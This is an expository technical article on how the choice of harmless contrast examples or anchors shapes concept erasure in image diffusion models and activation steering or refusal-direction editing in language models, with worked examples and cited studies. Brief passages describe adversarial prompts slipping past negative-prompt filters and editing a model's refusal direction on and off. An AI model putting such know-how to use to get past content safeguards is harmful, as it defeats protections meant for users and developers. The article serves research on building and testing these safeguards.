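# Choosing the Harmless Contrast Class When a Forbidden Behavior Is Specified as a Direction

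## Where the harmless examples enter

Developers of generative AI models sometimes need to stop a trained model from producing something specific, such as a trademarked character, a living artist's style or nudity. Retraining without the offending data is too expensive to do for every request, so they edit the existing model or intervene while it runs. In many of these methods, the developer specifies the forbidden thing by supplying examples that contain it and examples that don't, and the method acts on whatever separates the two sets. The forbidden concept or behavior is the *target*, and the acceptable examples are the *contrast class*.

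The second term comes from the philosophy of explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen read "why P?" as "why P rather than Q?", where Q stands for the alternatives the questioner has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts his example of a warped conductor. Someone who asks why it is warped may want to know why this conductor is warped rather than another, or why it is warped now when it was straight before.

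Suppose a company wants its image model to stop drawing Grumpy Cat, a real cat who became famous online for her frown. It could adjust the model until it fits pictures of her badly. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and found that the model also got worse at closely related subjects. This approach also doesn't specify what the model should draw when a user types "Grumpy Cat". Kumari and colleagues therefore let whoever runs the method choose a replacement, which they call the *anchor*. For Grumpy Cat, the anchor was "cat". They want the anchor to be broader than the target or similar to it, which allows many choices, since a Siamese cat and Garfield are both similar to Grumpy Cat.

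### How a prompt becomes an image

Kumari and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise. During training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to ordinary pictures and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each of a fixed number of steps, it uses the network to predict the remaining noise and removes some of it. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result at the end.

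The prompt influences each of those predictions. A text encoder turns the words into vectors (lists of numbers), and *cross-attention* layers combine them with the half-finished image. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) explains that the layer multiplies each word's vector by one matrix to get a key and by another to get a value. Comparing the key with the image's features shows which regions the word is relevant to, and the value carries what the word contributes there. So the model predicts different noise for the same noisy image when the prompt is "a cat" than when it is "Grumpy Cat". Erasure methods aim to change this prediction, which is the model's response to the prompt.

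The network can also predict noise for an empty prompt. Image generators routinely use this in *classifier-free guidance*, which exaggerates the prompt's effect:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\text{empty}) + s\,[\epsilon(\text{prompt}) - \epsilon(\text{empty})]$$

Here ε is a noise prediction, and s, a number greater than 1, sets the strength of the prompt's effect. Even when nothing is forbidden, that effect is defined relative to a baseline, which here is the prediction made with no prompt.

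### Training one response to match another

To erase Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them with the unedited model, and swapped "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. They then added noise to a cat image and ran the network on it twice, once with a prompt like "a cute little cat" and once with "a cute little Grumpy Cat". Training shrinks the gap between the two predictions:

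$$\|\epsilon(\text{noisy image, cat prompt}) - \epsilon(\text{noisy image, Grumpy Cat prompt})\|$$

To remove Grumpy Cat, "Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" holds the model's prediction for "cat" constant and trains its prediction for "Grumpy Cat" to match. Both prompts run through the same weights and contain the word "cat", so this training could also change the response to "cat". To prevent that, a second term in the objective keeps training the model on ordinary cat prompts with ordinary cat images. The procedure takes around five minutes per concept. Another variant mislabels the data by pairing "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a random cat, then trains as usual.

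Unified Concept Editing achieves a similar result by solving for new key and value matrices in a single calculation instead of training gradually. With the new matrices, an artist's name produces the output that "art" used to produce.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, classes such methods as anchor-based, with "weapon" to "tool" as its example. Its other class is anchor-free methods, which steer generation away from the target without a replacement. But an anchor-free method still has to compare the target with something. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, named no replacement in their method, ESD. They trained the response to the forbidden prompt to equal

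$$\epsilon(\text{empty}) - \eta\,[\epsilon(\text{target}) - \epsilon(\text{empty})]$$

where a frozen copy of the original model supplies every prediction and η sets the strength. The bracket is the target's effect relative to an empty prompt, and the minus sign reverses it. The empty prompt is the contrast class here, even though nobody had to write any harmless examples.

### Directions in activation space

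The same choice arises with a language model's activations. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has one vector, called the *activation*, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer adds its output to the activation and passes on the sum, so anything a developer adds at one layer carries forward to all the later ones, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) explains. A *direction* is a vector in this same space that researchers take to represent a concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist for concepts people would recognize, and that moving an activation along one of them strengthens the concept.

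The usual recipe for finding a direction is the *difference of means*, which Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, write as

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

where a(p) is the activation on example p, D₊ holds the examples of the target, and D₋ is the contrast class. In words: average the activations over each set and subtract. Akar built a direction for answering in German this way. The target examples were questions and responses in German, the contrast class was their English counterparts, and the activation came from the second-to-last token. With French counterparts, the same German texts and the same formula would have given a different vector.

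A direction has three uses, one of which is scoring inputs. An input's score is the dot product a·û, where û is u scaled to length one. A high score suggests that the target is present, and a cut-off turns the score into a simple detector.

To shift behavior, we replace a with a + αu while the model runs, and call u a *steering vector*. A positive α strengthens the target behavior and a negative α weakens it. Venhoff and colleagues did this with models that write out long chains of reasoning. Adding the vector for backtracking made the models abandon an approach and try another more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. This is some evidence that the linear hypothesis holds for backtracking.

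Replacing a with a − (a·û)û removes the entire component along û and leaves everything perpendicular to û unchanged.

All three formulas use the direction u but not the harmless examples themselves, so every later use of u is affected by what the contrast class put into it or kept out of it. The same is true for images, where the bracket in the ESD formula is a difference of this kind for a single pair of prompts.

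### Three jobs for the contrast class

A contrast class can define how harmless behavior differs from the forbidden behavior, set the target the edit moves the model toward, and specify what the edit must preserve. Methods assign these roles differently.

Difference-of-means steering uses the contrast class to compute the direction, which is the average target activation minus the average harmless activation. The developer chooses the coefficient α separately, and steering moves the average target activation to the harmless average only if α is −1. A detector only reads activations, so it doesn't move them.

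In matching objectives like the one for Grumpy Cat, the anchor "cat" determines both the response the model is trained to give and the gap that training tries to close. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SELECT* that researchers have mostly considered the first role and overlooked the second. They point out that changing the anchor changes the update, which acts on weights that many concepts share. They tested this on ten targets, changing only the kind of anchor and keeping the erasure algorithm and all settings fixed. Both the suppression of the target and the spread of damage to other concepts changed with the kind of anchor.

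*Negative prompting*, a common technique in image generators, makes it easier to see that defining the difference and setting the landing place are separate jobs. The user names something unwanted, and the program replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with that negative prompt.

$$\epsilon(\text{negative}) + s\,[\epsilon(\text{prompt}) - \epsilon(\text{negative})]$$

The negative prompt is now both the reference for the difference and the point from which the push starts. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* that this fails when an attacker writes a prompt that draws out nudity without mentioning it. The predictions for that prompt and the negative prompt nearly coincide, so the bracket shrinks toward zero, leaving ε(negative), the prediction for the forbidden concept. In their measurements, the gap was smaller for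 adversarial prompts than for benign ones throughout denoising. The first part of their repair keeps the bracket but changes the term in front of it to ε(empty), so that if the difference vanishes, the model falls back on its response to no prompt.

Preservation often falls to a separate list. Unified Concept Editing looks for the matrix W that minimizes

$$\sum_{c \in E}\|Wc - W^{\text{old}}c^*\|^2 + \sum_{c \in P}\|Wc - W^{\text{old}}c\|^2$$

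where E holds the text vectors of the concepts to erase and P those of the concepts to keep. The landing place is c\*: "art" for a named artist, an empty prompt for nudity. The second sum penalizes any change in the response to the concepts in P, for instance other artists. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) has a similar division of labor. Its anchor for any celebrity is "person", which the user supplies, and a random sample of 50 celebrities serves as concepts to preserve. Zhang and colleagues pair each anchor with a "retention set" of the target's near relatives, to mark where erasure should stop.

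Earlier methods were often more economical. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the usual arrangement, in which one neutral phrase such as "a photo", or an empty prompt, is the landing place for every forbidden concept and also the thing whose response must not change. (Their "target" is the replacement, the reverse of the usage here.)

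A single set of prompts can serve all three purposes. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi et al., 2026) retrains only the text encoder and leaves the image-making network unchanged. A language model writes a harmless partner for each forbidden prompt, for example pairing "a topless woman in garden" with "a woman in summer dress in garden". A discriminator network learns to tell the text vectors of the two sets apart, while the encoder learns to make them harder to distinguish, which moves the forbidden prompts over to the harmless side. Another loss term keeps the harmless prompts close to their original vectors. Because the discriminator compares the sets rather than individual pairs, a forbidden prompt has to become indistinguishable from harmless prompts in general but need not match its own partner.

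### The candidates

Seven kinds of counterpart recur across these methods.

- Null: an empty prompt, or no content at all. ESD compares every target with it.
- Parent: the wider category that the target belongs to. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* uses "robot" for R2D2, the Star Wars droid.
- Sibling: another member of the same category. Bui and colleagues try one spaniel, the Clumber, as the replacement for another, the English springer. Zhang and colleagues add the condition that the sibling must exclude the target's defining attributes.
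- The same prompt with the forbidden word deleted: "a naked woman on a beach" becomes "a woman on a beach". For artists, *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) sets "a painting by" a named artist against "a painting".
- The opposite: an example with the contrary property. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* uses "dressed person" for nudity, and Akar describes a method that finds a direction for truthfulness by comparing true answers with false ones.
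- A general pool: ordinary harmless examples that nobody has matched to the forbidden ones. Akar's direction for refusal is the average over a set of harmful instructions minus the average over a set of harmless ones.
- The average of everything: the mean over the whole dataset, target examples included. Venhoff and colleagues use it for backtracking and other reasoning habits, and call it a common heuristic where matched examples are unavailable.

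Some choices fit two descriptions. Deleting the painter's name from a prompt leaves the parent category, "a painting", and deleting the only word of a one-word prompt leaves the null. Bui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also test a concept almost identical to the target and one unrelated to it. For example, Bui and colleagues use "waste collection vehicle" as a synonym for "garbage truck".

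Subtracting the mean of the whole dataset from the target mean is also similar to using a general pool as the contrast. If target examples make up a fraction f of the dataset, the result is (1 − f) times the vector from subtracting the mean of the remaining examples, so it has the same direction and differs only in length.

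## What subtraction removes, with a worked example

Suppose that a model's activation for a piece of text is a sum of features. Each feature i has a fixed direction vᵢ, and the text contains some amount fᵢ of it. A constant part b is the same for every text:

$$a = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Averaging over the target examples replaces each fᵢ with its average over that set, and the same goes for the contrast class. Subtracting one average from the other gives

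$$u = \sum_i (\bar f_i^{+} - \bar f_i^{-})\, v_i$$

The constant b cancels, and so does every feature with the same average in both sets. Every other feature stays in u, weighted by the gap between its two averages, whether or not it is the feature the developer had in mind.

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) do this subtraction one feature at a time. They train a network to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (the usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*). Then they subtract each feature's average over one set of outputs from its average over the other.

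Cancellation is easiest to see with sentences that differ in one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds an emotion direction from 100 subjects, each of which appears in two sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The subjects cancel because each one is in both sets. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows that if the prompts for an age direction contrast young women with old men, steering an image along that direction changes the person's gender as well as their age. Gender is a *confound* here, an unintended feature that also differs between the sets.

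Training a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages doesn't avoid the problem. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) reports that contrast datasets often bring irrelevant features into the directions that both methods produce.

### A question about stab wounds

A developer wants to detect harmful requests to a language model, and perhaps also remove whatever makes them harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only three features matter: harm, how-to phrasing and violent topic. Suppose also that these features are perpendicular and b is zero. Forbidden requests average (3, 3, 2) on the three features, in that order.

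The developer first tries a general pool of requests for poems, recipes and film recommendations, which averages (0, 0, 0). The difference is (3, 3, 2), with length √22 ≈ 4.69, so û is (0.64, 0.64, 0.43). A natural cut-off is halfway between the scores of the two averages, at 2.35.

Now a user asks "How do I treat a stab wound?" This has no harm, but it has the same phrasing and topic as the forbidden requests, so its activation is (0, 3, 2). Its score is

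$$\frac{0 \times 3 + 3 \times 3 + 2 \times 2}{4.69} = 2.77$$

and the detector flags it. Real probes also fail on harmless look-alikes, as a later section describes. The same detector misses a request for a letter to defraud pensioners, if that request has harm 3 and neither of the other features. At (3, 0, 0), it scores only 1.92.

Removing the direction does more damage than a false alarm. The stab-wound question becomes

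$$(0, 3, 2) - 2.77\,\hat u = (-1.77,\ 1.23,\ 0.82)$$

The harmless request's phrasing and topic components fall by 59%, although both were acceptable. Its harm component drops from zero to −1.77, because the subtraction removes some of everything in û, including harm. It's hard to say what a model would do with a negative amount of harm, since ordinary text may never produce one. The fraud request still keeps 59% of its harm.

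Suppose the developer switches to a contrast class of harmless how-to questions about violence, on topics such as first aid and stage fighting. These average (0, 3, 2). The difference is now (3, 0, 0), which contains only harm. The stab-wound question scores 0, so removal leaves it unchanged. The fraud request scores 3, above the new cut-off of 1.5, and removal takes away all its harm.

A developer might also compromise and mix the two kinds of harmless example in equal numbers.

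| Contrast class | Its average | Difference | Cut-off | Stab-wound question's score | Stab-wound question after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pool | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 2) | 2.35 | 2.77 | (−1.77, 1.23, 0.82) |
| Half and half | (0, 1.5, 1) | (3, 1.5, 1) | 2.68 | 1.86 | (−1.59, 2.20, 1.47) |
| Look-alikes only | (0, 3, 2) | (3, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 0 | (0, 3, 2) |

The mixture fixes the detector on this question, but removal still pushes harm down to −1.59. Removal needs a closer match than detection in this example because it changes an activation in proportion to its score, while a detector only has to put the question on the correct side of the cut-off.

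The example also shows that a confound cancels when its average is the same in both sets, however much it varies within them, so individual pairs aren't needed. One way to make the averages equal is to add examples in which the confound is reversed. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction using statements that a city is in some country. The true statements also tend to contain closely associated words, such as "Beijing" and "China". Inserting "not" reverses this, because "Beijing is not in China" contains the associated words but is false. With both kinds of statement in the data, the association should roughly cancel.

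Marks and Tegmark tested the directions by adding them to a model's activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, including the negated city statements in the data used to compute the difference-of-means direction raised its effect from 0.77 to 0.85. But when they included "smaller than" statements with "larger than" statements, the effect fell from 0.71 to 0.26, even though detection improved. They found this surprising and left it unexplained. Balancing a known confound is sensible, but this result is a reason to test the new direction rather than assume it's better.

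### When the contrast is too close

The reasoning so far favors a contrast class similar to the target, but the class can be too similar. The developer has to estimate both averages from a limited number of examples. If the harmless examples contain nearly as much of the target feature as the forbidden ones, the true difference is small, and chance differences can obscure it.

Suppose activations have d coordinates, each with standard deviation σ within a set, and there are n independent examples per set. Each average is off by a random amount with variance σ²/n per coordinate. The errors of the two averages add, so the noise in their difference has typical length

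$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With 4,096 coordinates, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 100 examples per set, this is about 0.9. That's large compared with the 0.1 spread in any one coordinate, because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up.

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the true difference. If the true difference has length Δ, the cosine between it and the estimate (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is therefore about

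$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 0.82}}$$

where 0.82 is the squared length of the noise. For a true difference of length 3, as in the look-alike example, the cosine is 0.96. For one of length 0.5 it is 0.48. Removing a direction takes out a share of the true component equal to the cosine squared, so the first estimate would remove 92% of the harm and the second only 23%.

More data reduces noise but doesn't remove confounds. With the close contrast class, raising the direction's cosine with pure harm from 0.48 to 0.96 takes 36 times as many examples, or 3,600 per set, which may be feasible if a language model writes them. With the general pool, the cosine is 0.63 at 100 examples per set and would reach only 0.64 with infinitely many. A developer with thousands of examples can use a very close contrast class, but a developer with fifty may do better with a somewhat looser class that leaves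 a bigger difference to find.

Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. In the data for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the variation was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Noise then concentrates there too, so the cosine depends on how much the true difference overlaps with those dimensions. An ordinary cosine can also overstate how much two directions differ in practice, because it counts disagreement in dimensions where activations barely vary. A cosine that weights dimensions by their variance was much better at predicting how well a truthfulness probe trained on one kind of data worked on another (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). So 0.96 and 0.48 are best read as an illustration of how quickly a small difference gets lost.

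*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025), by Wang, Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence of the problem in a real model. They made steering vectors for five behaviors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 50 pairs for each behavior. Each pair had the same question with opposite answers. GPT-4o-mini then judged the features in each vector from written descriptions and rated over 93.6% of them irrelevant. The vectors captured only 42.2% of the relevant features. These percentages count features without regard to size and don't separate chance noise from confounds. The raw vectors still raised the success rate for sycophancy from 2% to 20%, and subtracting the irrelevant features and adding missing relevant ones raised it to 34%.

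Pairing can reduce the noise without requiring more examples. When both members of a pair are about the same chef, whatever is peculiar to that chef enters both averages and cancels. If ρ is the correlation between the two members' deviations from their own set's average, the typical length of the noise becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

At ρ = 0.9, the noise in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.29, and the cosine for the small difference rises from 0.48 to 0.87. At ρ = 0, which would happen if someone collected the two sets separately and matched them at random, pairing doesn't reduce the noise. The subtraction is the same with or without pairing, because the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the averages. The benefit comes from writing each harmless example to share as much as possible with its forbidden partner.

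Subtraction can help a lot when the shared part is much larger than the difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how closely directions built from different texts line up with a gradient, which is the direction that most increases a chosen score. A gradient is not an activation, but the same statistics apply. Every direction built from real text had a cosine near 0.02 with the gradient, and the difference of interest was only 0.00142. The effect was 0.502 standard deviations when the measurements were compared item by item, but only 0.0803 when they were treated as two independent samples.

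### Where the activation lands

Even with a perfect direction, we still have to choose how far to move along it. Plain removal sets the component along û to zero, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero doesn't necessarily mean the behavior is absent. Typical activations are often far from zero, and most behaviors are usually present to some degree.

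Suppose the forbidden examples average 5 along û and the harmless ones average 2. Plain removal sets both averages to 0, which is 2 below the harmless average and possibly outside the model's normal range. Subtracting the full difference of 3 lowers the forbidden average to the harmless average of 2, but if the program steers every request, it also lowers the harmless average to −1.

Marshall and colleagues propose *affine editing*, which removes the component and then puts back the harmless average. If m is the mean activation of the contrast class, the edit is

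$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u + (m \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u$$

Every activation now has a component of 2, whatever it started with. Adding αu can then set the component to any other level, and α = 1 sets it to 5, the forbidden average.

They tested this on ten openly released language models. They wanted to switch refusal on and off, so their contrast class was ordinary instructions that a model would answer. In Llama 3 8B, affine editing made the model's behavior depend less on the prompt than simple addition did. The control wasn't perfect, since the best settings were α = −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. The difference was clearest in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model that produced strings of nonsense under plain removal but coherent text under affine editing. They didn't see the same collapse in Llama 2, so whether setting the component along the direction to zero is harmless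 depends on the model.

Affine editing can't correct a bad direction. In the stab-wound example, the general pool averages zero, so the edit gives the same result as plain removal, including the harm value of −1.77.

### Taking the spread into account

Two other methods use how the activations vary as well as their averages. The simpler one multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within the sets and how they vary together:

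$$w = \Sigma^{-1} u$$

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier from 1936. Marks and Tegmark use it when the test data come from the same source as the training data, and the plain difference otherwise.

The adjustment helps with confounds that vary widely within each set, but it magnifies those that are nearly constant within each. In the general-pool example, if phrasing and topic each have variance 4 within the sets, harm has variance 1, and the features don't vary together, the adjusted weights are (3, 0.75, 0.5). The stab-wound question now falls below the cut-off. If instead almost every forbidden request starts with "How do I" and almost no ordinary request does, phrasing varies little within either set. With a variance of 0.25 for phrasing and 1 for the other two features, the weights become (3, 12, 2), and the detector mostly detects how-to questions.

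The other method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at telling two sets apart exactly when the sets have the same mean. LEACE is the smallest edit, in average squared distance, that makes the means equal. For two sets, their formula reduces to

$$a' = a - \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\, u$$

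where μ is the mean of all the examples together and Σ is their overall covariance. The fraction uses the covariance-adjusted direction to decide how far to move, and the movement itself is along the plain difference of means. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that plain removal is a special case of LEACE, for activations that average zero and have equal, uncorrelated spread in all directions.

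LEACE moves the average of each set to the overall mean, which is 3.5 for equally large sets with averages of 5 and 2. That makes sense for hiding a person's gender from a hiring classifier, where neither group is the safe one. For a forbidden behavior, it moves harmless requests toward the forbidden side. Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE on refusal in preliminary experiments, where it didn't improve control and often made it worse.

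Accounting for the spread can still reduce *collateral damage*, the loss of acceptable content or ability. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from language models at every layer. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores covariance. The older method also sets the removed component to zero instead of its mean, so the comparison doesn't show how much of LEACE's advantage comes from using covariance and how much from preserving the mean.

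Both methods need the same two labelled sets as the difference of means. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) shows that LEACE and plain removal delete the same subspace and differ only in what they do to the rest. A new linear classifier trained on the edited activations without regularization makes the same predictions with either method. So if u contains a confound, LEACE removes that too. Sometimes this does little damage to other tasks. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

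The problem can be worse when the confound is strongly tied to the target. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube from numerical summaries of chest X-rays, while trying to keep the summaries useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Chest tubes and that diagnosis often occur together, so the difference between patients with and without tubes also contains the diagnosis. LEACE removed some of the diagnostic signal, yet a classifier could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The paper's alternative makes the means for patients with and without tubes equal within each diagnosis group. In effect, it compares tube patients with other patients who have the same diagnosis, which is the look-alike contrast class again. This recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost, and tubes remained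 about as hard to detect as after LEACE.

A theoretical argument also supports the plain difference of means. In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI considers labels that are noisy, or that name something correlated with the concept the model actually uses. Any linear predictor that beats a constant guess on those labels must have a positive dot product with u. Among all directions of equal length, u therefore has the best guaranteed effect on the unknown concept. But the theorem does not limit the effect on other concepts. In the stab-wound example, a predictor of how-to phrasing also beats a constant guess when the contrast class is a general pool, so the theorem guarantees that steering along u changes the phrasing too.

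### When features don't simply add

The opening formula assumes that each feature has one fixed direction and contributes independently of the others. The developer can still do the subtraction if this is false, but the result may not mean what they think.

A feature's direction can depend on context. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction. In the smaller model, averaging over both kinds of statement could cancel much of the signal the developer wanted, which may partly explain why that combination steered so poorly.

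Features can also interact. Suppose a request is forbidden when it has exactly one of two features. The forbidden examples are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the harmless ones are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both sets average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference between their means is zero and LEACE has nothing to remove, although a nonlinear classifier could easily separate the sets.

In *superposition*, as Kaneko and colleagues describe it, each neuron helps encode several features and each feature is spread across many neurons. A model with more features than dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular. The formula for u still holds, so a well-matched contrast class can still isolate the harm direction. But if a first-aid feature has a cosine of 0.3 with that direction, removing the direction will also remove part of the first-aid feature.

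Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering worked more reliably when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun attributes the unreliable cases to behaviors that a single direction approximates badly. The differences could also disagree because the pairs are noisy or because confounds vary between them, and better examples would fix those problems. But if Braun is right about a given behavior, no contrast class will produce a single vector that steers it reliably.

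## Choosing a replacement for a trademarked character, an object or an artist

Kumari and colleagues mostly chose the next broader category as the anchor. They replaced Grumpy Cat with "cat", Snoopy with "dog", the clownfish Nemo with "fish" and R2D2 with "robot". To erase four artists (Vincent van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski), they used paintings in general as the anchor. They collected captions close in meaning to "painting" and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh" to make the forbidden versions.

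Ideally, the "cat" prediction that the "Grumpy Cat" prediction is trained to match would come from an untouched copy of the model. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues take it from the model they are editing, assuming that its response to "cat" hardly changes. If that response gets worse, the response to "Grumpy Cat" does too, so the extra training on ordinary cat pictures is important for keeping both accurate.

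They also tried two other anchors for Grumpy Cat: British Shorthair, a breed, and Felidae, the family that also includes lions and tigers. Both worked, judging by sample images, but one target is weak evidence that the choice of anchor doesn't matter. One of their main measures also couldn't have compared anchors fairly, because changing the anchor changes what it measures. It uses CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, to determine whether a picture looks more like the target or the anchor.

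### Why a close anchor does less damage

Unified Concept Editing, the method that solves for new matrices in one calculation, makes it possible to work out what an anchor does to other concepts. Take a single target with text vector c and an anchor with text vector c\*. Minimizing the objective given earlier, with the target and all the kept concepts in it, yields

$$W = W^{\text{old}} + W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)\,c^\top M^{-1}$$

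where M is the sum of the products ccᵀ over the target and every kept concept, plus a small penalty on changing W at all. The response to some other concept b therefore changes by

$$(c^\top M^{-1} b)\; W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)$$

The number in the first brackets measures how much b overlaps with the target and doesn't depend on the anchor. The rest is the gap between the model's old responses to the anchor and to the target. So the damage should fall mainly on the target's neighbors whatever the anchor is, and it should increase with the gap.

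Suppose the target is the English springer, a breed of spaniel. If the anchor is an empty prompt, the edit pushes a Border collie away from everything that distinguishes "English springer" from that prompt, including being a dog. If the anchor is the Clumber spaniel, the edit pushes the collie only along the differences between the two spaniels. If the anchor is a synonym such as "springer spaniel", the difference is close to zero, so the edit leaves almost everything unchanged, including the springer it was meant to remove.

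This is exact only for a method that edits a matrix in one step. Methods that retrain the network gradually can behave differently, so the predictions need testing.

### Seven replacements for the same target

Bui and colleagues ran such a test on Stable Diffusion. They built a set of 25 concepts, NetFive, from the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that they could check the results with an existing image classifier. The concepts form five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one main concept and four related ones.

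They picked the relatives by checking which classes the classifier confused with the target. The unedited model generated 500 images of English springers, and the classifier ranked Clumber spaniel among the ten most likely classes for 315 of them, but Border collie for only 39. These counts roughly measure visual similarity, and anyone with a suitable classifier can repeat the method for another target.

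After each erasure, they generated 500 images for each of the 25 concepts and counted how often the classifier's top five guesses included the right name. They first used an empty anchor. Erasing the English springer reduced its own score to zero and lowered the scores of the other dogs, while the scores of most vehicles and instruments did not change. The exceptions were the bell cote (a small belfry) and the oboe, which the original model already drew badly. Their scores fell whichever concept was erased.

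Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns and nudity also had little effect on the 25 concepts, which is some evidence that unrelated concepts such as school buses are safe. But the set contains no singers or painters, so it doesn't test the concepts that erasing Taylor Swift or Van Gogh would be most likely to harm.

The main experiment took one target in each group and erased it with seven different replacements: a synonym, two close relatives, the parent category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. The results mostly fit the formula:

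- Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts and were also the worst at removing the target.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.
- Close relatives that weren't synonyms preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. The Clumber spaniel worked well for the English springer, and a moving van or a school bus for the garbage truck.
- Parents still harmed the target's relatives. "Dog" did so for the English springer, and "musical instrument horn" for the French horn.

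Damage stayed local with every replacement, as the formula predicts. The same patterns appeared in a later version of Stable Diffusion, except that the fragile concepts included the projector instead of the oboe.

It's less clear how well the parents removed the target. Bui and colleagues describe small drops in erasure, with scores of 83% for garbage truck to "truck", 91% for the French horn and 78% for cassette player to "audio device". They define the score as the share of images in which the classifier still finds the target, which would mean that erasure mostly failed. That is hard to reconcile with "small" drops. If the figures are actually success rates, the parents removed the target reasonably well. The finding about damage to relatives doesn't depend on which reading is right.

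A sibling works better than a parent, even though "dog" includes the springer, perhaps because the model's typical dog looks less like a springer than a Clumber spaniel does. The formula depends on the distance between the model's responses, and a dictionary's hierarchy is only a rough guide to that distance.

### Searching for the replacement automatically

Choosing a sibling by hand is easy for one dog and tedious for a thousand characters. Bui and colleagues therefore let the training process choose, in a method they call Adaptive Guided Erasure. For each target it solves

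$$\min_{\theta'}\ \max_{r}\ \Big[\|\epsilon'(\text{target}) - \epsilon(r)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon'(r) - \epsilon(r)\|^2\Big]$$

where r is the replacement, ε is the original model's prediction, ε′ is that of the edited model, whose weights are θ′, and λ sets the balance between the terms.

The maximization selects the replacement r that makes the bracket largest. The first term is large when r differs from what the model currently produces for the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has already changed the model's response to r, which favors concepts near the target that the edit easily affects. The minimization then adjusts the model so that the target produces r, while r itself produces what it did before the edit.

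In practice, r is a weighted mixture of words. The search starts with equal weights on the 100 candidates whose text vectors are nearest to the target's. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to increase the bracket, then adjusts the model slightly to decrease it. The first term doesn't prevent the search from choosing the most distant candidate, so the result depends on which candidates are on the list.

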